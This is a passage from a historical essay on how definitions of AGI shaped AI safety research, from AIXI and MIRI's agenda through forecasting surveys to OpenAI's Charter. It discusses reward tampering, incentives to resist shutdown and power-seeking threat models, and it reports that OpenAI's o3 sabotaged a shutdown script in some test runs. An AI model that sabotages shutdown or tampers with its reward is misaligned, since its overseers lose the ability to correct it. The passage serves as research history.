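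This seems to conflict with Omohundro, who expected almost all systems to protect their measurements of success from corruption. The difference lies in the agent's goal. A machine that aims to cure diseases would need accurate figures, because a false report that everyone is well would not help it, while a machine that aims for a high number in the report would have a reason to falsify it. Legg and Hutter's agents are of the second kind. Everitt and colleagues report that an agent is much less prone to tampering if it plans ahead and judges the results by a reward function programmed in advance. But an agent that learns what to value from people while it works might influence them to teach it a goal that is easier to achieve.

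An agent that maximizes the sum of its future rewards has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects that sum to be positive. If it expects to collect another 0.4 by running and nothing once switched off, preventing the switch-off gains it 0.4. Jarryd Martin and colleagues showed in 2016 that if AIXI's rewards ran from −1 to 0, it would prefer its experience to end, because death has a value of 0 in the mathematics. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible safety use for this, since a machine with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it was clever enough to work out how, before it became a danger to anyone else.

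Most of the work on shutdown aimed at corrigibility, which means that a machine cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. One approach adjusts the rewards so that the agent neither gains nor loses from being interrupted. Another leaves the agent unsure what people want, so that it treats a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that being off is better. But this second kind of agent may carry on if it thinks the person is making a mistake, and researchers have disagreed about whether that is a flaw or a virtue.

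In the formula, π is a fixed rule, but a real program may be able to rewrite itself. Omohundro argued that it would normally leave its goals alone, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed their concern for their children. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016, under three conditions. The agent must judge possible futures by its present goals, it must foresee how changing itself would affect its later behaviour, and the goals themselves must not favour the change. Some common learning methods break one of these conditions. For example, Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, works as if the agent will always act optimally later, so it doesn't account for changes to the agent's program.

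The last group of problems arises because the formula separates the agent from its environment. The two exchange only actions, observations and rewards, as a player and a chess computer do. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and a falling brick can destroy it. AIXI can't properly represent itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself. It also has unlimited time to compute, whereas a real machine may have to bet on the fiftieth digit of pi before working it out. Standard probability theory doesn't help here, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

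### What MIRI took up in 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, centred its research on the problems of agents that are part of their world. Without MIRI, these problems might have remained puzzles for mathematicians. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published its technical agenda in 2014, which had three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue the goals people give them, making them tolerate correction when their designers get something wrong, and specifying the right goals.

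Much of the first part started from the gap between AIXI and a real machine. Soares and Fallenstein treated Hutter's theory as a good description of learning and acting for an agent outside the world, and asked for an equivalent for an agent inside it. They also wanted a theory of how such an agent should make decisions. Normally an agent chooses and the environment responds. If another program has read the agent's code and predicted its choice, the agent and its environment are no longer separate, and the standard theories can recommend choices that seem clearly wrong.

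Another question was how an agent could trust an improved version of itself. It could require a mathematical proof that its successor would reason correctly. But results going back to the logician Kurt Gödel show that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove its own reliability, so it can't prove the reliability of a successor that reasons in an equally powerful way. An agent that required proof would have to build successors with weaker logic than its own, which would hinder the repeated self-improvement needed for an intelligence explosion.

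MIRI's researchers used the history of chess to defend studying machines with unlimited computing power, which nobody has. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by examining every line of play. No computer could do that, but the idea showed what a practical chess program had to approximate. MIRI hoped to do the same for a safe agent. Its best-known result, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Everitt and colleagues called it impressive and noted that it avoids the Gödelian obstacles for agents that reason about improved versions of themselves.

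It was still far from a design for a machine. Shannon's idea led to working chess programs because they searched moves roughly as he described. The most capable AI systems, however, turned out to be large neural networks whose workings their builders could not interpret. By 2024 MIRI had shifted its main effort to policy and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

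There is strong evidence that a definition shaped the abstract parts of MIRI's agenda, because Soares and Fallenstein begin with Hutter's model and list what it lacks. The evidence is weaker for the work on goals and correction, since Good had already written about giving machines the right aims in 1959 and MIRI would surely have studied those problems without a formula for intelligence.

### How far the picture spread

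In their review, Everitt and colleagues defend Legg and Hutter's definition by arguing that it "measures what matters for control". If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, they say, the one with much higher intelligence by this definition will typically get its way. A machine that is better than people at achieving goals, and has different goals, would therefore tend to prevail over them.

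The conclusion may be right, but the measure doesn't guarantee it. In the toy case, the generalist has the higher score, but the specialist would win a contest in environment A by 1 to 0.6. The measure averages over all computable environments, nearly all of which are nothing like Earth, while control depends on ability in this particular world, including skills such as persuading people and breaking into computers. The word "typically" allows for this gap, but the gap is large. The review also defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which adds a human threshold that the formula lacks.

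Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the connections between research agendas is more useful as evidence of influence. They compared published lists of problems and, for three universities' groups, inferred the agendas from recent papers. This is how some of their groups of problems match MIRI's 2014 agenda and a 2017 collection from DeepMind, one of several attempts to restate such problems for machine learning systems:

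| Problem | MIRI, 2014 | DeepMind, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the machine the right goals | Value specification | Reward gaming, side effects |
| Making sure it keeps pursuing them | Highly reliable agent design | Self-modification |
| Being able to correct it | Error-tolerant design | Safe interruptibility |
| Avoiding disasters while it learns | – | Safe exploration, distributional shift |
| Withstanding hostile inputs | – | Robustness to adversaries |

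The top three rows fit the assumption that both groups had in mind an agent that pursues a goal. The other two come more from experience with machine learning. Everitt and colleagues mention that a standard game-playing program makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, during its training. Those mistakes are harmless in a game, but nobody would let a real robot learn that way. Researchers would not have noticed this problem by studying an ideal agent with unlimited time to think.

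The agendas overlap partly because some of the same people worked on them. Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was an author of its 2017 collection, along with Everitt and Orseau. The first author, Leike, had written his doctoral thesis under Hutter. The lists are therefore not independent discoveries of the same dangers, but the definition could reach a major company's research fairly directly, through the people who had developed it.

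Harms that don't come from the agent's own goals got much less attention in these agendas. Only the broadest one, from the Future of Life Institute, covered AGI's legal, economic, political and military consequences. The formula has a single agent, and everyone else is part of the environment. This makes it easy to ask what the machine will do to people, but hard to ask who owns it or to raise Gubrud's question of what happens when two governments each have one.

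### General ability without a single agent

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas objected to Legg and Hutter's whole framework because it starts with an agent, a goal and an environment already in place. They argued that intelligence includes the process by which a distinct agent with goals comes into being. This idea about how minds develop gave safety researchers little to work on.

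Eric Drexler made a more practical objection, telling Everitt and colleagues in 2017 that AGI need not be an agent that plans to achieve a goal. He developed the idea in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected AI to grow as a collection of services. One program might translate, another design computer chips, and others do a growing share of AI research. Together they could do anything a general agent could, and could even improve themselves faster than people could, but none would have long-term plans for the world. If so, people might avoid much of the danger by keeping the services separate and their tasks limited.

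The universal intelligence measure puts no limits on an agent's inner workings, so one could treat Drexler's whole collection of AI services as a single agent and give it a high score. That score wouldn't show whether the collection would behave like one agent with one goal, defending itself and gathering resources. Omohundro's argument depends on the assumption that anything so capable would behave this way, which Drexler disputed.

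Bostrom had already replied to ideas like this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as had the independent researcher Gwern Branwen in 2016. They accepted that a tool without goals of its own might be safer, but doubted that people would stop at such tools. They argued that an AI is more useful the more someone hands over to it, and that a company whose program does the whole job will beat a rival whose program only gives advice. Everitt and colleagues add that a system made only of specialised tools might still behave like an agent.

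The reply's point about incentives has held up well. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could use websites on a person's behalf, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which could write, run and correct software. Companies were soon deploying such agents in large numbers, as the Singapore Consensus noted in 2026. These agents have also become good at what Legg and Hutter described. The ARC-AGI-3 test places an AI system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

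Drexler was closer to right about how the systems are built. The same model can answer a single question or work for hours as an agent, depending on the software around it. Astra's scores show that this software can make a large difference to what the model achieves. Companies run many copies at once on separate tasks, which looks more like a collection of services than like AIXI. But the services share one very general model rather than being separate specialised programs, so keeping them narrow is harder than Drexler had hoped.

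There is some evidence of the behaviour that Omohundro predicted, though its cause is uncertain. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. It may have reasoned that it couldn't finish the problems if it was off, which would be instrumental convergence on a small scale. But its training had probably rewarded it for getting round obstacles, and it may have treated the script as another obstacle, without any plan to preserve itself.

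## Doing human work and transforming the economy, 2005 to 2024

### The employment test

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". His article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, argued that machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the work that people do for pay. Researchers could therefore measure progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines did acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

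A machine taking this test doesn't need to hide its speed at arithmetic, which an employer would value. It also has to do the work, whereas in Turing's game a machine only has to talk about it. But its score depends on whether the examiner counts occupations or individual jobs. Suppose a country has ten occupations, and nine of them employ 10 people each while the tenth, driving, employs 910. A machine that can only drive can do 10 percent of the occupations and 91 percent of the jobs.

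Someone could also pass the employment test by writing thousands of separate programs, one for each job. Nilsson hoped instead for a general system that would start with many built-in abilities and that people could teach, much as Turing had suggested educating a "child machine". Either approach could pass his test, but they raise different safety problems. For example, a program that can only do bookkeeping is unlikely to break into a computer network.

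Unemployment is the risk the test most obviously suggests, but economists and computer scientists didn't need the test to notice it. Nilsson had written about AI, jobs and income in 1984. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne scored 702 occupations by how much they relied on dexterity, creativity and social skill, which required no definition of human-level AI, and estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation.

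### Asking experts for a date

The idea of defining AI by the work it can do had more influence on forecasting. The researchers who ran earlier polls had each asked about something different. In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues about "intelligence at adult human level". Respondents to a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a 50 percent chance that AI would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and produce research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

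Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as matching a typical person in most professions, which was close to Nilsson's idea. The median answers from their 170 respondents were 2022 for a 10 percent chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. For the 50 percent chance, the median was 2040 among the 72 respondents who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the most cited authors in AI.

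Müller and Bostrom then asked what HLMI would lead to. The median respondent gave a 75 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The average estimate of the chance that HLMI would lead to an existential catastrophe in the long run was 18 percent overall, 24 percent among the AGI conference attendees and 8 percent among the most cited authors. The definition of HLMI covers only what a machine can do, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about its goals and who would control it.

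### Every task or every occupation

A later series of surveys kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. It required unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while the earlier definition required them only to match a typical person in "most professions". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey in the series, which 2,778 researchers answered in late 2023.

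Some respondents were instead asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The two versions ought to produce similar dates. If a machine can do every task, it can do all the tasks in any job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the forecasts put it many decades later:

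| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The later date in the first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 and 2116 by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50 percent. People often call these years the median answers, as Sarma and colleagues do, but neither is the median of the answers respondents gave. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers. Among people asked to name a number of years, the median for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, or about 2043 and 2093. That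 reduces the gap to 50 years, which is still large.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Automation may seem more distant when people imagine a surgeon at work than when they read the abstract phrase "every task." Respondents may also have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption, which is plausible because Sarma and colleagues themselves describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

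Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave a year for a set probability, and the other half gave a probability for a set year. For HLMI, the first group's combined forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years, and the second group's after 34.

Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He found that the earlier date, for tasks, had received far more publicity, so a combined figure would make selective quotation harder. But it would also hide that the respondents, taken together, contradicted themselves.

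Forecasts also depend on whether a definition requires machines to do most human tasks or all of them. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could do in the future. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do 90 percent of these tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. By that forecast, going from 90 to 99 percent would take as long as reaching 90 percent.

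### What newer surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires more skill than Müller and Bostrom's, but leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person.

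The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050. Quoting only the year makes the forecast sound more confident than it was, because the two estimates together imply only about a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) by 2050.

There are good reasons to think these dates are too late. The median expert on the same panel forecast that by the end of 2026, AI models would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had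 generally expected slower progress.

Other forecasters have narrowed the question to a single job. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This applies Nilsson's test to the one occupation that could speed up all the others. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computing and mathematics.

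### Defining AI by its effects

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published an essay explaining the organisation's interest in advanced AI. He used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be broader than AGI, since AI might have such an effect while lacking many human abilities.

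Karnofsky gave several examples of AI that would count as transformative. It might do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, at about the cost of human workers. It might take over scientists' work in inventing another technology that changed the world, or change the world directly through surveillance or weapons. A government using obedient machines to control its population is therefore as relevant to this definition as a machine that disobeys its makers. The universal intelligence measure had led researchers to focus on the machine's goals, but the definition of transformative AI also covers misuse and politics.

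The definition's weakness is that nobody can test a new model against it. Historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began, and a funder that waits for a comparable change to appear in the statistics will have waited too long to prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people start using it and when society visibly changes. In American manufacturing, large productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread much faster because companies can deliver it over the internet, but a forecast of AGI in 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right.

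In recent surveys, people answer questions about AI's abilities differently from questions about its effects. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports on a study that questioned economists, AI company employees and others between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the experts expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would have had an impact at least as great as agriculture's, which would qualify as transformative.

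### Forecasts from computing power

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon transformative AI might arrive, and in 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report that estimated this from computing power. The method, known as biological anchors, compares the computation needed to train a transformative program with the computation that someone could afford:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was equivalent to about 10^15 simple calculations per second.
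2. Use biology to estimate how much computation the training might take. A person reaches the age of 30 in about 10^9 seconds, so a brain does about 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 calculations in that time. Another anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that ever evolved, which comes to about 10^41.
3. Forecast how much computation a developer could buy each year, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets.
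4. Give each anchor a weight, and work out the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount in each year.

The two anchors above differ by a factor of 10^17, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, several of which extrapolated from the training of existing neural networks. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. Sarma and colleagues mention analyses with newer data that arrive at about 2030.

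Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He had a point about the low anchor in its raw form, since Google's PaLM, a language model announced in 2022, took more than 10^24 calculations to train and didn't transform the world. But Cotra had expected a program to need considerably more than a human lifetime's worth, and defenders of her method saw the anchors as rough limits. The method's lasting contribution was probably to make people state their assumptions about hardware, algorithms and spending, so that others could correct them.

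Cotra needed to choose a specific ability for the calculation, since nobody can calculate how much computing power a revolution requires. One of her main examples was a program that could do the work of a remote professional. Open Philanthropy had defined AI by its effects partly to avoid depending on human-level ability, but its best-known forecast ended up using a standard close to the employment test.

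### Economic growth and automated science

The definition also made economic growth a topic in AI safety research. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year, about ten times its recent rate. Output would then double in less than three years, rather than the 23 years it takes at 3 percent growth.

Davidson starts from a feedback loop in economic history. For most of the past, more food allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI systems could replace human researchers, higher output would pay for more computers, which would run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again.

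The main objection is that some steps may be hard to speed up. Suppose machines can instantly do 90 percent of the work of developing a drug, but the remaining 10 percent is waiting to see how patients respond. The whole process is then at most ten times faster. Sarma and colleagues describe a later model by Davidson, from 2023, in which AI might go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years, because each partial gain makes the next one come sooner.

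In 2021, Karnofsky defined the important kind of AI solely by its ability to do research. He called it PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which would automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He introduced the term partly to avoid the arguments about AGI, since a system that could automate science might be narrower than a human mind and still cause an explosion of new technology. PASTA is easier to test for than transformative AI because people can check whether a machine completes a research project. Several developers have since made a related ability, automated AI research, a capability threshold in their safety frameworks.

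Policy researchers adopted the broader term "transformative AI". Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described transformative AI as something that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. It covered inequality, races between countries, and the institutions that might manage them. Some of this returned to the problem that Gubrud had raised in 1997 and that technical researchers had largely left aside. Others used "transformative" for much smaller changes, and Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later proposed reserving "radically transformative" for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

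### Two definitions built around danger

A machine can do most paid work, or change the economy, without threatening anyone's survival. Two reports from 2020 and 2021 therefore defined AI by the properties that would make it dangerous.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that their model accurately represents what they could gain by having power over people.

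These properties are the ingredients of Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources. Carlsmith turned them into a calculation of the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has happened:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
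| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power altogether | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Critics objected that multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps tends to produce a small number. The result is sensitive to the probability assigned to each step, and would be 53 percent if every step were 90 percent likely. The table is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy and someone who thinks people will stop a misbehaving system in time might both estimate the risk at 1 percent, but they would want different research.

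Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) called an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity itself has, in a way that humanity couldn't stop. This definition doesn't mention planning. A swarm of simple machines would be prepotent if they built copies of themselves from common minerals and couldn't be cleared away once released, even though no machine in it would have strategic awareness. A highly capable, scheming program that people could reliably switch off would meet Carlsmith's definition but wouldn't be prepotent.

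This definition let Critch and Krueger ask how people might come to release such a technology. Its developers might not realise that it was unstoppable, or that it was misaligned. Someone might release it on purpose, or several groups might each build a part without coordinating. They also discussed social conditions that make these events more likely, including people becoming too dependent on machines and developers racing each other. Their 29 research directions therefore include problems involving many people and many AI systems, whereas Carlsmith's definition leads mainly to the question of how to stop one kind of system from seeking power.

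Both reports state a definition and then derive risks from it, so a reader can see how the definition shapes the scope. But the definitions were surely chosen with those risks already in mind. Critch and Krueger were worried about interactions between many systems and many people, and wanted a term that would remain useful if the technology changed.

### The turn to machine learning in 2016

In June 2016, a few weeks after Karnofsky's essay, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which many researchers regard as the start of safety research on ordinary machine learning systems. In November, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, wrote an essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment. The close timing of these works isn't enough to show that the new definition produced the new research.

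*Concrete Problems* is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers didn't intend. It illustrates five research problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). Its owner can't inspect every room, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It mustn't experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

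None of this depends on transformative AI. Amodei and colleagues say that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion needlessly speculative. They justify their choice of problems by pointing to trends in the technology, such as the promise of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and the growing autonomy of AI systems.

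Christiano's standard for AGI was much the same as other people's, but his argument depended on how people would build it. He thought they might reach roughly human-level ability by scaling up neural networks and reinforcement learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers already knew enough about the future system to start working on its safety, and couldn't excuse themselves by saying it was too early.

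The success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, explains this turn better than a change of definition does. Neural networks had been winning image recognition contests since 2012, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Even MIRI, which hadn't replaced its idea of a powerful goal-directed agent with Open Philanthropy's definition, published a second research agenda in July 2016, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, alongside its work on ideal agents.

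Deep learning also let researchers try their ideas on working systems, which they could not do with AIXI. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for one. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the movement from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Companies later used the same basic method to make language models more helpful.

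Safety researchers still drew some of their problems, including reward hacking and side effects, from the older picture of an agent pursuing a goal, as the 2018 map of research agendas shows.

Funding provides stronger evidence of the definition's influence. Open Philanthropy made risks from advanced AI a major priority in 2016, and Karnofsky's essays justified this by arguing that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Later that year the organisation gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million. An inclusive definition made it easier to fund machine learning, economics and policy together. But Open Philanthropy had already given more than $1 million to AI safety research in 2015, before Karnofsky published the definition, and several researchers behind *Concrete Problems*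 were among its advisers. They could have persuaded it to fund work on machine learning even with a different definition.

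## OpenAI's Charter and its retreat from AGI, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018, OpenAI published a one-page Charter describing how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson had suggested a similar standard in 2005, but OpenAI was trying to build systems that met it. The Charter also promised that if a suitable rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help.

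### What the definition leaves open

In the Charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous" could describe either what a system can do unsupervised or what people let it do. Suppose a program can run a company's accounts on its own, but a person must approve every payment. The program is highly autonomous in the first sense, but under the second a developer could avoid ever having AGI by keeping the approval step. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous, because a collection of specialised programs might qualify, as it might in Nilsson's employment test.

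The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or at what cost. Grace and colleagues included cost by asking about machines that work "better and more cheaply" than people. Under the Charter's wording, a program that outperformed every accountant but cost a hundred times as much would still count towards AGI, though hardly anyone would use it.

The hardest words are "most" and "valuable". Imagine an economy with 100 workers, and a machine that is better than people at everything clerks and programmers do but can't do any of the carers' work:

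| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Kinds of task | Is the machine better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 60 | $30,000 | 10 | No |
| Clerks | 30 | $40,000 | 15 | Yes |
| Programmers | 10 | $150,000 | 15 | Yes |

The machine outperforms people at 30 of the 40 kinds of task, or 75 percent, but in only 40 percent of the jobs. The work it can do accounts for $2.7 million of the $4.5 million in wages, or 60 percent. It is therefore AGI if one counts tasks or wages, but not if one counts jobs.

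If economic value is measured by wages, which seem the most natural measure, the machine could stop being AGI because it was so successful. Suppose companies start using it, and competition from it cuts programmers' pay to $30,000. The total wage bill falls to $3.3 million and the machine's share of it to 45 percent, so the machine no longer qualifies. Avoiding this would require using wages from before the machine arrived. Wages also leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

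The Charter doesn't say who decides these questions. OpenAI later stated on its website that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. That decision mattered to Microsoft, which stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

Little evidence suggests that the Charter's definition of AGI set OpenAI's research agenda. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to do "the research required to make AGI safe" but didn't list any research problems, and it had begun its work on learning from human preferences before 2018. The definition fits more closely with the Charter's concern about power. Whoever owned machines that did most paid work would be very powerful, and OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power".

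### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

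A leading project has less reason to cut corners if its closest rival drops out and lends it staff and computers. But a company would only promise to help a rival this way if it cared more about how AGI turned out than about who built it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that OpenAI did, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". His remark is quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure as a more conventional company.

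The sample trigger works best when one project is clearly ahead. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals are equally close, and there is a 90 percent chance that one of the three will build AGI within two years. Each then has a 30 percent chance of being first. If "success" means building AGI first, neither rival meets the trigger, even though OpenAI was worried about exactly this kind of race. If it means building AGI within two years, whether first or not, both rivals might meet it, and OpenAI would then have to help two companies that were competing with each other.

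### The argument that the trigger had been met

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI's own promise now required it to give up. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises the post, which has the same title. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been moving his predictions earlier, and they now put AGI about two years away.
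2. Rankings of AI models put OpenAI's best models behind those of Anthropic and Google.
3. A rival is therefore close to building AGI before OpenAI does.
4. So OpenAI should stop competing and start assisting.

Step 3 doesn't follow. Altman was predicting when AGI would arrive, and presumably expected OpenAI to build it. Someone can think AGI is two years away without giving any particular rival a better-than-even chance. The rankings compare released models on the tasks of the day, and the order often changes when someone releases a new one. They don't show what each company has in its laboratory or how fast it is improving.

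Step 4 also has problems, starting with the two-year figure, which is only an example of a possible trigger. OpenAI would also have to judge that Anthropic or Google was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the company it chose would have to want the help. Lawyers might object too, since an agreement between competitors that one will leave the market can break competition law.

OpenAI had therefore not broken a clear promise, but the objections also show how little it had promised. OpenAI alone judges whether each condition is met, and if close rivals and a two-year forecast from its own chief executive aren't enough even to start a public discussion of the clause, it is hard to imagine what would be. The clause may expire unused, because no rival can build AGI first if OpenAI has already built it, as Brockman suggested in September 2026 that it might have.

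In 2018 OpenAI proposed a remedy for the race it feared, one that a single company could begin by itself. That race has since arrived. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who no longer think they can safely slow down on their own, and who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. One of them is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called racing ahead at all costs absurd.

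### Aiming past AGI

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI differently, as "generally smarter than humans". This definition mentions neither autonomy nor work, so a program that only answered questions might meet it. There is also no agreed test for being generally smarter than people, whereas the Charter's definition at least points to jobs and wages as things to measure.

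In that essay, OpenAI still cited the stop-and-assist clause as one way it had given itself the right incentives. It also thought AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. But much of its concern was now about what would come after AGI. It expected progress to continue past the first AGI, and warned that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world".

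In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work on that problem. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the former student of Hutter's who had led the work on DeepMind's 2017 list of safety problems. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. They said they were focusing on superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level".

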